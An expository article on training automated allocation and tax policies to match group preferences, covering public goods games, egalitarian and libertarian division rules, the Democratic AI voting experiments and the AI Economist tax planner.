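# Aligning automated allocation policies with collective preferences from human feedback

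## The allocation game and the terms it needs

An allocation policy is a rule that determines each person's share based on what people have and do. Tax schedules and company bonus schemes both contain such rules. Researchers have begun to write them as neural networks, which are programs that learn from data, and to train them on the votes, comparisons between outcomes, or behavior of the people who will live with the result. The aim is a policy that those people would choose. Building one takes engineering, but it also raises the much older question of what it means for a group to want something when its members want different things.

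A game with four players contains most of the difficulty of aligning an allocation policy with collective preferences. Each player holds some coins and decides in private how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and an automated agent must divide it among the four in a way they would choose. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a neural network to win the votes of people playing this game, and the rules below come from their paper.

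### The rules

Economists know the setting as a public goods game: players pay into a common fund, which grows by a fixed factor and then goes back to the players in shares. Here there are k = 4 players and the growth factor is r = 1.6. At the start of each round player i receives an endowment of $e_i$ coins and pays a whole number of them, the contribution $c_i$, into the fund. The player keeps the rest. Nobody sees the others' choices before making their own. Once the fund has grown, player i gets a payout $y_i$ from it and so ends the round with

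$$\text{return}_i = y_i + e_i - c_i$$

The four payouts always add up to the whole fund, which is 1.6 times the sum of the contributions. The allocation policy only sets the four shares, which sum to one, so it cannot create coins or hold any back.

A game lasts ten rounds, and each player's endowment stays the same throughout. One player, the head player, always receives 10 coins a round. The three tail players receive equal endowments of between 2 and 10 coins each, depending on the group. A contribution of 2 coins is all that a player with 2 coins has but only a fifth of what a player with 10 has, so it helps to track the relative contribution, $c_i/e_i$, as well as the absolute amount.

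### Why everyone keeps everything

Suppose all four players have 10 coins and the policy divides the fund equally. This version is common in experimental economics; *The determinants of trust*, for instance, used it with representative samples in six OECD countries. If C is the sum of all contributions, each player's payout is 1.6C/4, or 0.4C, and

$$\text{return}_i = 10 - c_i + 0.4\,C$$

If one player pays in one more coin, that player gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6. The other three players get 0.4 each without doing anything, so the group turns 1 coin into 1.6.

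The table gives the results when each player either pays in all 10 coins or keeps them all.

| Players who pay in 10 | Fund after growth | Payout to each player | Return to those who paid | Return to those who kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 48 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 16 | – |

Each player ends with 6 more coins by keeping than by paying, whatever the other three do. If none of the others pays, keeping gives 10 and paying gives 4. If all three pay, keeping gives 22 and paying gives 16. All four players face the same choice, so all four keep their coins and end with 10, although each would have had 16 if all had paid.

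If all four players contribute nothing, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes as a set of choices from which nobody gains by moving alone. It is the only equilibrium in a single round, because a player gains 0.6 coins for each coin they keep instead of contributing. When everyone contributes fully, each player could therefore gain 6 coins by defecting alone. Repeating the game with a known last round does not help, since players who care only about their own coins will contribute nothing in that round, so they have no reason to contribute in the one before, and so on back to the start. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine learning applied to social and economic rules, points out that games without a known end often have several Nash equilibria, including some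 in which everyone cooperates.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from the first row of the table to the last is a Pareto improvement, since every player gains 6 coins. The players' individually sensible choices therefore lead to an outcome that all four would prefer to leave together. A situation in which each individual's interest conflicts with the group's in this way is a social dilemma. With equal division, the game is a social dilemma whenever r is between 1 and k, because a coin in the fund is then worth more than a coin to the group but less than a coin to its owner. The same problem can arise in large groups. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes a version with groups of 100 in which each coin contributed gives every member 0.3 coins. Contributing one coin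 produces 30 coins for the group but leaves the contributor 0.7 coins worse off.

Free riding means taking a share of the fund while contributing little or nothing to it. A player who keeps 10 coins while the other three contribute theirs is clearly free riding, and ends with 22 coins to their 12. If nobody contributes, all four players keep their 10 coins and there is no fund to share, so nobody is free riding, but each still has an incentive not to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this incentive the free rider problem and distinguishes it from free riding itself.

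An outcome with a free rider can pass the Pareto test. When three players contribute their coins, one keeps his, and the fund is split equally, the free rider ends up with 22 coins and the others with 12 each. As long as the split stays equal, any change in contributions would leave the free rider with fewer than 22, so no Pareto improvement is possible. Objecting to this outcome therefore requires a view about fairness, or at least about whose gains count for how much.

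The equilibrium is a decent guide to the direction in which groups drift, but it describes individual players poorly. Real players do not start at zero. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, people who saw only their own payoffs after each round began by contributing 49 per cent of their endowment and fell to 18 per cent by the ninth round. Those who saw information about the other players instead went from 47 to 29 per cent. The faster fall in the first group suggests that much of the decline comes from players learning what serves their own interest. In *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers*, the average contribution fell from 6.53 tokens to 1.07 over 27 rounds, but 21 per cent of participants still contributed something in the last round.

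The formula uses 0.4 because the allocation policy splits the fund four ways regardless of who paid. A policy that divides the fund differently changes how much players get back from each coin they contribute.

### Measuring productivity and equality

Two numbers describe how a group has fared. The surplus is the sum of all returns divided by the sum of all endowments:

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{\sum_i (y_i + e_i - c_i)}{\sum_i e_i} = 1 + 0.6\,\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i e_i}$$

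The second form follows because the payouts add up to 1.6 times the contributions. Surplus ranges from 1, when everybody keeps everything, to 1.6, when everybody contributes everything. If four players have 10 coins each and one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, it is 58/40, or 1.45. The second form doesn't include the shares, so for a given set of contributions, every way of dividing the fund yields the same surplus, and a policy can raise productivity only by getting people to contribute more.

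The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. For n people with amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_i x_i}$$

The numerator adds up the gaps between all pairs of people, counting each pair twice. The most unequal endowments in the experiment are (10, 2, 2, 2). The head player has 8 more coins than each of the three tail players, who all have the same amount, so the numerator is 2 × 3 × 8 = 48. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 16 = 128. The result is 0.375, which Koster and colleagues round to 0.38 and compare to the inequality of present-day Russia. The comparison is loose, because the coefficient for a group of four cannot exceed 0.75, even when one player holds every coin.

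One can apply the formula to endowments, as here, or to what players end up with. When Koster and colleagues judge a policy, they apply it to each player's total return at the end of a game. The free rider's group, with returns of 22, 12, 12 and 12, then has a Gini coefficient of about 0.13. The coefficient is 0 both when nobody pays and each player ends up with 10 coins, and when everybody pays and each ends up with 16, so it doesn't show how well off the players are.

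### One person's wishes and four people's

With equal endowments, all four players prefer everyone paying in to everyone keeping their coins. With unequal endowments, they may not. If the players start with (10, 2, 2, 2) and everyone pays in everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins, and equal division gives each player 6.4. Surplus is at its maximum, the Gini coefficient of the returns is 0, and the tail players have more than tripled their coins. But the head player would have kept 10 by staying out, so the move is not a Pareto improvement. If the policy instead gave each player 1.6 times what they had paid in, the head player would get 16 of the 25.6 coins and each tail player 3.2. Everyone would gain, but the returns would be as unequal as the endowments.

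An agent that served only the head player, or only one tail player, could easily choose between these two divisions. Aligning a policy with one user can be hard, since the user's wishes may be vague or badly expressed, but the agent has only one set of wishes to get right. With four users, the agent could know every preference perfectly and still not know what to do, because their preferences conflict. Tacchetti and colleagues call this the problem of group alignment.

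Recent work on AI alignment treats the difference as one of kind. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes the aim for a divided group as balancing the parties, including minorities, rather than fitting the dominant preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that in formal models with many stakeholders, no single objective can satisfy them all. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as the group grows. In the allocation game, even two players' interests conflict, because once the fund's size is fixed, any coin given to one is unavailable to the other. But the conflict is partial, since all players want the fund to be large, and a policy that keeps people contributing can leave everyone better off than having no fund.

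### What each field contributes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a policy is a function from situations to actions, which may be partly random. For the allocating agent, the situation is the set of endowments and contributions in the current round, and the action is the four shares. Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The designer chooses the reward, and if it is surplus, training will favour policies that draw in contributions, however unequal the outcome.

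Preference learning supplies a reward when nobody can write down the right formula. Researchers collect preference signals, such as votes, comparisons, rankings or behaviour, and fit a model that predicts what a person would prefer. The prediction serves as the reward. As Tacchetti and colleagues note, this has become a standard step in fine-tuning large language models.

Separate predictions about four people must still be combined into one decision. Social choice theory studies aggregation rules, which are procedures that turn many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. Majority voting is the best known. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) objects to training on a single reward meant to represent everyone, because this resolves conflicts between people without showing how. The choice of aggregation rule affects who gets what. In the example with endowments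 of (10, 2, 2, 2), adding up the coins ranks the two divisions equally, while a majority vote favors equal shares three to one.

That vote took the contributions as given, but people may change what they contribute in response to the rules. A mechanism is a set of rules, fixed by a designer, under which people choose their actions and receive outcomes. Mechanism design studies how to set those rules so that people acting in their own interests produce the result the designer wants. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, because bidding more risks overpaying and bidding less risks losing the item at a price they would have accepted. In the public goods game, the mechanism includes the growth factor, the private choice of contributions and the allocation policy,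 but the agent may change only the allocation policy.

The need to anticipate responses also complicates the learning. Garrido-Merchán stresses that a learner may treat other people as part of its surroundings only while their behaviour stays fixed, and players in a ten-round game adapt to the policy they meet. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trained an allocating agent among simulated players whose strategies evolve. In the (10, 2, 2, 2) game, for example, the head player does best under equal division by paying nothing. If the tail players still pay in all they have, the fund comes to 9.6 coins and each of them ends the round with 2.4. Under the division they voted down, they would each have had 3.2 if everyone had kept paying in.

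## Productivity, equality and free riding under three rules of division

Equal division gives a rich head player a good reason not to contribute to the fund, and without the head player's coins the fund is worth little to anyone. Koster and colleagues took equal division and two other rules from theories of distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy concerned with who should get what, and measured how much people contributed under each.

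### The rules and the ideas behind them

The strict egalitarian rule is the equal division already described. With C for the sum of all contributions, every player gets the same payout:

$$y_i = \frac{rC}{k} = 0.4\,C$$

Under radical equality, everyone has an equal claim on what the group produces, whatever they put in. Koster and colleagues cite the philosopher Kai Nielsen's defence of this idea.

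The libertarian rule gives players back their own contribution with the growth added:

$$y_i = r\,c_i = 1.6\,c_i$$

This follows Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, and that nobody may take it from them only to make the distribution more equal. Under this rule, each player's contribution to the public fund is in effect a private investment that pays 60 per cent, regardless of what the others do.

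The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to relative contributions. With $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$ for player i's relative contribution and P for the sum of all four,

$$y_i = rC\,\frac{\rho_i}{P}$$

This rule draws on the idea in Ronald Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* that people are responsible for their choices but not for the advantages they started with. A tail player who contributes all 4 of their coins gets the same payout as a head player who contributes all 10 of theirs.

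The formulas match the philosophy only loosely. Nozick's theory depends on how people acquired their holdings, and in the game a random draw decides who gets 10 coins. Dworkin would presumably object to the unequal endowments themselves, but the liberal egalitarian rule corrects for them only when dividing the fund, so a head player who contributes nothing still keeps all 10 coins.

When all four endowments are equal, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are equivalent. Each player's relative contribution is then $c_i/e$, where $e$ is the shared endowment value, so $C/P$ equals $e$ and both rules pay player $i$ $1.6\,c_i$.

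### Endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4

In this example, the head player has 10 coins and each tail player has 4. If everyone contributes all their coins, the fund grows to 35.2 coins. The table compares that case with the equilibrium among selfish players, who care only about their own coins in a single round.

| Rule | Returns if all give everything (head / each tail) | What selfish players give | Returns among selfish players (head / each tail) | Surplus | Gini coefficient |
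|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 8.8 / 8.8 | nobody gives anything | 10 / 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Libertarian | 16 / 6.4 | everybody gives everything | 16 / 6.4 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.8 / 8.8 | tails give everything, head nothing | 10 / 6.4 | 1.33 | 0.09 |

*The surplus and Gini columns describe the outcome among selfish players.*

Under the libertarian rule, each player gets back 1.6 coins for every coin they contribute, so everyone contributes their whole endowment and receives 1.6 times that amount. Growth is as high as it can be, and inequality is the same as at the start.

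Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players get more credit for each coin, because one coin is a quarter of a tail player's endowment but only a tenth of the head player's. Each extra coin a tail player contributes returns at least 1.6 coins to that player, and more if the head player has contributed, so selfish tail players give everything whatever the others do. The fund then holds 19.2 coins before the head player adds anything. He ends with 10 coins if he gives nothing, 9.7 if he gives 1, 8.9 if he gives 5 and 8.8 if he gives all 10, so he gives nothing.

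Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a head player who contributes nothing receives nothing, so he is opting out rather than free riding. The rule deals with free riding well enough, but it has a problem with players opting out.

Both egalitarian rules are meant to give each tail player 8.8 coins, but neither does when players are selfish. The head player then gets 6 coins more under the libertarian rule than under the liberal egalitarian one, and the tail players get 6.4 each under both. The libertarian outcome is therefore a Pareto improvement, even though the Gini coefficient rises from 0.09 to 0.20. Someone who still prefers the liberal egalitarian outcome must think the extra equality is worth the head player's loss of 6 coins, even though nobody else gains any. Some egalitarians do think so, and their critics call this levelling down.

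But the comparison changes if the head player is a little less selfish or slow to work out the incentives. If he gives 5 coins while the tail players give everything, the fund is 27.2 coins, the relative contributions sum to 3.5, and each tail player gets about 7.8. Even a single coin from him raises each tail player's payout to 6.7. So if tail players give everything, they are indifferent between the two rules when the head player is perfectly selfish, and better off under the liberal egalitarian rule when he gives anything.

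Strict egalitarian division requires much larger contributions to benefit the tail players. If all four players give the same fraction f of their endowments, each tail player ends with 4 + 4.8f, which is more than the libertarian 6.4 only when f is above one half. In the public goods experiments described earlier, people typically started by contributing about half and then gave less over time.

The best rule for the majority therefore depends on how far real people depart from selfish play, which algebra cannot determine. It also depends on the endowments. If each tail player has e coins and everyone pays in everything, liberal egalitarian division gives the head player 4 + 1.2e coins. He could have kept 10, so he gains only when e is above 5. A selfish head player stays out when tail endowments are 2 or 4 and pays in everything when they are 6, 8 or 10.

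### What people did

In their first experiment, Koster and colleagues put 756 people into groups of four, with 10 coins a round for the head player and 2, 4 or 10 for each tail player. Every group first played ten rounds under strict egalitarian division, then two more ten-round games with the same endowments. One of these two games used either the libertarian or the liberal egalitarian rule, and the other used an early version of the policy that the researchers were training to win votes. Players knew how the game worked but were not told the formulas, so they had to learn each rule from its payouts.

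The table gives the direction in which contributions moved over the ten rounds, with the published P values.

| Rule and player | Tail endowment 2 | Tail endowment 4 | Tail endowment 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian, head | fell (P = 0.023) | fell (P < 0.001) | fell (P < 0.001) |
| Libertarian, head | rose (P < 0.001) | rose (P < 0.001) | rose (P < 0.001) |
| Liberal egalitarian, head | no clear change (P = 0.139) | no clear change (P = 0.601) | same rule as libertarian |
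| Liberal egalitarian, tails | rose (P < 0.001) | rose (P < 0.001) | same rule as libertarian |

Contributions mostly changed in the direction that self-interest predicts, as people learned to contribute or withhold depending on which earned them more. The changes over time were modest, though. Under the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules, the round number accounted for only 1 to 7 per cent of the variation in the head player's contributions.

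Under liberal egalitarian division, the tail players' prospects depend on the head player. If he is selfish and the tail players have 2 or 4 coins each, his contributions should drift towards zero. The published tests find no reliable drift in either direction, although the paper's illustration for endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2) describes him as ceasing to contribute. A flat average can also hide large differences between head players. The preprint by Koster and colleagues reports that in the first round, across all the mechanisms they tested, most head players gave nothing, half or all of their coins. Some real head players therefore do give 5 out of 10, at least at first.

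Koster and colleagues also compared head players across groups. A head player always has 10 coins, so any difference in what head players gave must come from the others' endowments. Under strict egalitarian division, those endowments had no detectable effect (P = 0.745). Under liberal egalitarian division, head players gave less when the tail players were poorer (P < 0.001), and the tail endowment accounted for 7 per cent of the variation. The researchers conclude that inequality dampened productivity.

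That conclusion needs some care, because under liberal egalitarian division inequality also changes the head player's return on contributing. When everyone gives everything, the head player gets back 0.64 coins for each coin paid in if the tail players have 2, 0.88 if they have 4, and 1.6 if they have 10. Head players who cared only about their own payouts would produce the same pattern. The libertarian rule is a cleaner test, since the head player gets back 1.6 coins per coin whatever the others have. The preprint reported a strong effect under that rule too (P < 0.001), but in the published paper it is no longer significant (P = 0.069, accounting for 2 per cent of the variation). The two versions report very different degrees of freedom for this test, so the analysis evidently changed between them. The published figures are decent evidence that head players respond to a poor return, but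 only weak evidence that they respond to inequality itself.

The design is also flawed because every group played the strict egalitarian game first, as a tutorial, and Koster and colleagues did not balance the order of the two later games across groups. Some of the contrast between falling and rising contributions could therefore reflect experience with the game. They report a near-identical pattern in their second experiment, which is stronger evidence for the contrast because they balanced the order of the two mechanisms they compared.

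### A family of rules with two dials

Nothing restricts a designer to the three named rules. Koster and colleagues placed them in a larger family with two parameters, both between 0 and 1. The parameter w sets how much a player's payout depends on the player's own contribution, as against the average contribution of the other three. The parameter v sets whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of the endowment. With $c_{-i}$ and $\rho_{-i}$ for the averages among the other players, the two components are

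$$y_i^{\text{abs}} = r\,[\,w\,c_i + (1-w)\,c_{-i}\,]$$

$$y_i^{\text{rel}} = r\,\frac{C}{P}\,[\,w\,\rho_i + (1-w)\,\rho_{-i}\,]$$

and the payout mixes them:

$$y_i = v\,y_i^{\text{rel}} + (1-v)\,y_i^{\text{abs}}$$

The four payouts add up to the fund for any w and v. The libertarian rule is w = 1 and v = 0, the liberal egalitarian rule is w = 1 and v = 1, and the strict egalitarian rule is w = 1/4 with any v. At w = 0, each player's payout comes entirely from what the others paid in.

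At v = 0 the incentives are simple. The average $c_{-i}$ doesn't include player i's own coins, so one more coin from player i raises that player's payout by rw and costs 1. Contributing pays only if

$$r\,w > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > \frac{1}{1.6} = 0.625$$

The threshold depends on neither the endowments nor what the others do. Equal division, at w = 0.25, falls far short of it. Another way to write the same rule makes the reason plainer:

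$$y_i = \frac{rC}{4} + r\left(w - \tfrac14\right)(c_i - c_{-i})$$

Each player gets an equal share of the fund, plus a bonus for paying in more than the others' average or minus a fine for paying in less. Koster and colleagues cite a 2000 economics experiment by Josef Falkinger and others in which incentives of this general kind raised contributions.

The rule with w = 0.65 and v = 0, just above the threshold in this family, should appeal to selfish players. Each coin paid in returns 1.04 coins to the player who paid it, so all four players give everything. With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), the head player ends with 12.6 coins and each tail player with 7.5. The tail players would get only 6.4 from selfish play under either the libertarian or the liberal egalitarian rule, and the head player would keep only 10 by staying out of the liberal egalitarian fund. So if people were perfectly selfish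 and understood the rules perfectly, none of the three named rules would be the majority's best choice.

Real players have to discover the rule by playing, and a gain of 0.04 per coin is very hard to notice in ten rounds. A head player who sees much of the growth on his coins go to the others may also resent it enough to stop contributing. Koster and colleagues ran a tournament among rules from this family, with neural networks that imitated human players as the voters, and the liberal egalitarian rule won.

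### Writing the objective down instead

A designer could also ignore the players' opinions, write a formula for what counts as a good outcome, and have a learning system find the policy that scores highest. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) did this for income tax, using a formula that multiplies equality by productivity.

Gather-Trade-Build is a simulated economy in which four or ten agents, depending on the version, move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade these with each other, and build houses for coins. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on building skill. Each agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its own utility, which rises with coins at a diminishing rate and falls with labour. The agents are not told whom to trade with or what to specialise in. Those with low building skill learn to gather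 and sell materials, and those with high skill learn to buy materials and build.

Another neural network, the planner, sets the agents' tax rates over a simulated run of ten tax years. At the start of each year, it chooses a marginal rate from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 5, for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the agents pay their taxes and receive equal shares of the revenue. The planner, whose reward is calculated with the formula, observes incomes, possessions and market prices but not skill.

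This planner can choose only how much to collect and from which incomes. It always returns the money in equal shares, as under the allocation game's strict egalitarian rule. An agent who sat idle all year would receive the same share as the busiest builder, and the tax doesn't depend on whether someone with a low income can't earn more or won't try.

Training the planner and the agents together is difficult because each changes the problem the other is learning to solve. If the planner raises taxes while the agents are still unskilled, the agents bear the cost of labour but keep little of the income, and they learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the agents for 50 million steps without taxes, gradually phasing in the cost of labour. They then introduced taxes over a further billion steps, gradually raising the maximum rate and starting with rates that were close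 to random, so that the agents learned to cope with many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. The planner failed to improve when it started too soon.

### What the tax planner found

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no tax, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a schedule from Emmanuel Saez's theory of optimal taxation. Saez's formula derives the best rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. The planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula in a simplified economy where 100 agents each make one decision about how much to work. The formula is known to be right in that economy, so the match was a useful basic check that the method works.

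In the full simulation, the planner scored about 12 per cent higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity with four agents, and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. Zheng and colleagues also trained the planner to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and on that measure it beat the Saez tax by 8 per cent with four agents and 2 per cent with ten. To make the comparison fair, they searched for the elasticity at which the Saez tax performed best. But on equality times productivity the US schedule often beat the Saez tax, especially with ten agents, so the planner's lead over its strongest competitor can be smaller than its lead over the Saez tax. In one of the six layouts, the planner's lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant.

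The tax schedule was neither progressive nor regressive. With four agents, the highest marginal rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on the brackets either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The schedule changed with the map and the number of agents, and Zheng and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for the pattern. Compared with the other tax systems, the schedule made incomes at least 9 per cent more equal and moved 46 per cent more wealth from the most skilled builder to the rest. Having no tax always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality.

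High earners in the simulation learned to exploit the dip in rates by bunching their income into some years instead of spreading it evenly. Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent on income up to 160 coins and 10 per cent on anything above. An agent who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 each year, a total of 160. An agent who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next pays 80 on the first 160 and 16 on the rest, a total of 96. Agents did not bunch their income under the US schedule, where rates only go up and bunching would have increased their tax. The planner lost some revenue to bunching but still collected more than any other system.

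One result helps explain why tax formulas can fail. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the two least skilled agents earned less, although both earned far below 204, because the top builder built less and bought less wood and stone from them. Saez's theory assumes that each person responds to tax independently of everyone else, so it leaves out this effect. An ordinary regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of 0.87, but the Saez tax worked best with a value of about 3.

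### Why a product is a value judgement

Multiplying equality by productivity may look like a neutral way to respect both. It isn't, and a little algebra shows whose coins it counts. Zheng and colleagues define equality for N agents as

$$\text{eq} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G$$

where G is the Gini coefficient. This is 1 when all have the same and 0 when one agent has everything. Productivity is the sum of everyone's coins. Multiplied out, the product is the total number of coins minus the gaps between all pairs of agents, added up and divided by N − 1. With the agents in order from poorest to richest, so that $x_1$ is the smallest amount and $x_N$ the largest, this becomes

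$$\text{eq} \times \text{prod} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{2(N-j)}{N-1}\,x_j$$

For four agents, the weights on an extra coin are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, from poorest to richest. The richest agent's weight is 0 because the added inequality exactly cancels the added wealth.

In the allocation game, when the three tail players receive equal returns and the head player receives more than each of them, the product of productivity and equality is four times a tail player's return and does not depend on the head player's. With selfish players and endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules therefore tie at 25.6, although the head player ends with 16 coins under the libertarian rule and 10 under the liberal egalitarian rule. Training a planner on this product would not favor the libertarian outcome, even though it is a Pareto improvement.

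A designer who multiplies equality by productivity takes a substantive position, on everyone's behalf, in the dispute between Nozick and the egalitarians. Those weights are defensible, and many people would rather help the poorest than the richest. The formula also counts only coins, so an agent who earned more by working longer is treated as simply richer. Labour appears in the agents' own utilities but not in the planner's product. The second objective also favours poorer agents, because Zheng and colleagues weighted each agent's utility by the inverse of income. The choice of objective affected the ranking, since the Saez tax always beat the US schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

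*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about the AI Economist's results, and adds that they depend on the agents being limited to the actions the simulation allows. The agents can shift income between years, for instance, but cannot hide it, and they have no opinions about fairness. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept the result, which they describe as having marginal rates above 50 per cent at every income and as high as 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' description of low rates outside the heavily taxed brackets, unless "low" is only relative. An earlier version of the study included human volunteers playing under the planner's taxes, and Tacchetti and colleagues call the results somewhat equivocal. Zheng and colleagues say their findings are not ready for use as real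 policy.

### Later planners

Later work has mostly given the planner a richer economy or changed how it learns. *TaxAI*, a simulated economy in which households decide how much to work, spend and save, lets a government learn wealth and consumption taxes along with income tax. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) extended TaxAI with a basic income, whose size the government learns jointly with the taxes. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) applied the approach to a tax game with several groups. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) returned to the AI Economist's economy and gave the planner a learned model of the society it governs. Its measure of social welfare is still equality times productivity, so an extra coin for the richest agent adds nothing to welfare.

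Other researchers replaced the planner with a large language model. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that such a planner produced the best social outcome of four tax systems, ahead of the Saez tax. In *LLM Economist* (2025), which used language models for the workers as well, the planner raised social welfare 93 per cent above a US baseline, but a tuned Saez schedule raised it 114 per cent. The language model had set lower rates throughout, which kept people working but redistributed less. The researchers had started tuning the Saez schedule from the language model's own solution. The two findings need not conflict, because a Saez schedule's performance depends on the elasticity chosen for it, and beating a badly tuned schedule is weak evidence that a planner is good.

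*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tests language models as the authority that distributes welfare within a community. This matters for whose values a policy contains. Zheng and colleagues wrote their weights down, so anyone who dislikes a weight of zero on the richest agent can find it and argue with it. When a language model decides the shares, the weight it gives each person has to be inferred from its decisions.

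## What counts as human feedback about an allocation

A designer who would rather not choose everyone's weights can train the policy on people's own preferences. Researchers have collected at least four kinds of preference signal. People can vote on a rule after living under it, compare hypothetical allocations, fill in a ranking or a budget ballot, or respond to the rule by choosing whether to contribute. The signals come from different people with different amounts at stake, and two signals from the same person can conflict.

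| Signal | Who gives it | What they stand to gain or lose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote after living under a rule | Recipients, who in the allocation game also pay into the fund | Their own income in later rounds | How strongly they prefer the rule, and why |
| Comparison of hypothetical allocations | Often bystanders, sometimes donors, volunteers or staff | Usually nothing directly | What it is like to live with the result |
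| Ranking or budget ballot | Residents who will use the projects | Public spending in their area | How much more they want one project than the next |
| Contributing or withholding | Everyone in the game | Coins in the current round | Whether they think the rule is fair |

### Votes after playing

In the main experiments by Koster and colleagues, each group again played a tutorial game and then one game under each of two "referees", A and B. One referee was the policy the researchers had trained to win votes. The other was either one of the three rules from distributive justice or a policy trained on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. Players knew before playing under either referee that they would have to choose between them.

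After the vote, the group played four more rounds for money. The chance of playing them under a given referee equalled that referee's share of the four votes, so each vote shifted the chance by 25 percentage points and nobody could gain by voting for the referee they liked less. A player who expected to earn 2 more coins a round under A than under B would earn 8 more over the four rounds, so voting for B on principle would mean giving up only a quarter of that, or 2 coins, on average.

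Most players seem to have voted based on their own payouts anyway. Koster and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each of three quantities shifted the chance of a vote for the trained policy. Each quantity is the difference between the ten-round totals under the two referees. The table gives the t statistics from their preprint, each of which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are statistically significant.

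| Rival | Player's payout divided by endowment | Player's payout in coins | Whole group's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.70 | 1.93 | −0.30 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.70 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.50 |
| Policy trained on self-interested players | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 |

Payout relative to endowment was the only predictor significant against all four rivals. The preprint also calls it the strongest predictor in every case, but payout in coins has larger t statistics against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. The group's contributions were never significant. Players apparently gave a referee no credit for a larger fund beyond what it added to their own payouts.

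Koster and colleagues infer that players judged a referee's generosity in proportion to what they had started with. If $\beta_1$ is the weight on relative payout and $\beta_2$ the weight on payout in coins, one more coin for a player with endowment e shifts the vote by

$$\frac{\beta_1}{e} + \beta_2$$

When $\beta_1$ is positive, a coin influences a player with 2 coins more than a player with 10. That could reflect a sense of proportion, but some of it could also come from the coins' monetary value. To keep the stakes similar across games, the researchers converted coins into pounds at a rate that fell as the group's total endowment rose. A coin in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group, with 16 coins in total, was worth 2.5 times as much as a coin in an equal group with 40. Head and tail players in the same group had the same exchange rate, so comparing them would help separate the two explanations, but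 the reported regression combines all the endowment conditions.

Payout is also an imperfect measure of how well a player did, because it leaves out the coins the player kept. A head player who opts out of the liberal egalitarian fund gets no payout but keeps his 10 coins.

### Interest or value

After voting, the players answered seven questions by choosing A or B, such as which referee was fairer, which was better at encouraging collaboration and which would lead to everyone doing better. Every answer except the one about leniency predicted the vote, with t statistics above 4. The answer to "Which referee will lead to you individually doing better?" was by far the strongest predictor, with a t statistic of about 26. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested.

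The evidence for "not exclusively" is weaker. Players answered just after choosing a referee, and people tend to speak well of what they have just chosen. They even rated the trained policy, a neural network, as more transparent or predictable than an equal four-way split, which Koster and colleagues concede is perhaps incongruous. Their answers about fairness may also reflect little more than loyalty to the policy they chose.

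The regression provides somewhat better evidence. Players chose the trained policy over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules more often than payouts and contributions can explain, so something else affected their votes. The debriefing answers account for part of it. But adding inequality or the other players' payouts to the regression worsened the fit, so there is no direct sign that voters considered what happened to anyone else.

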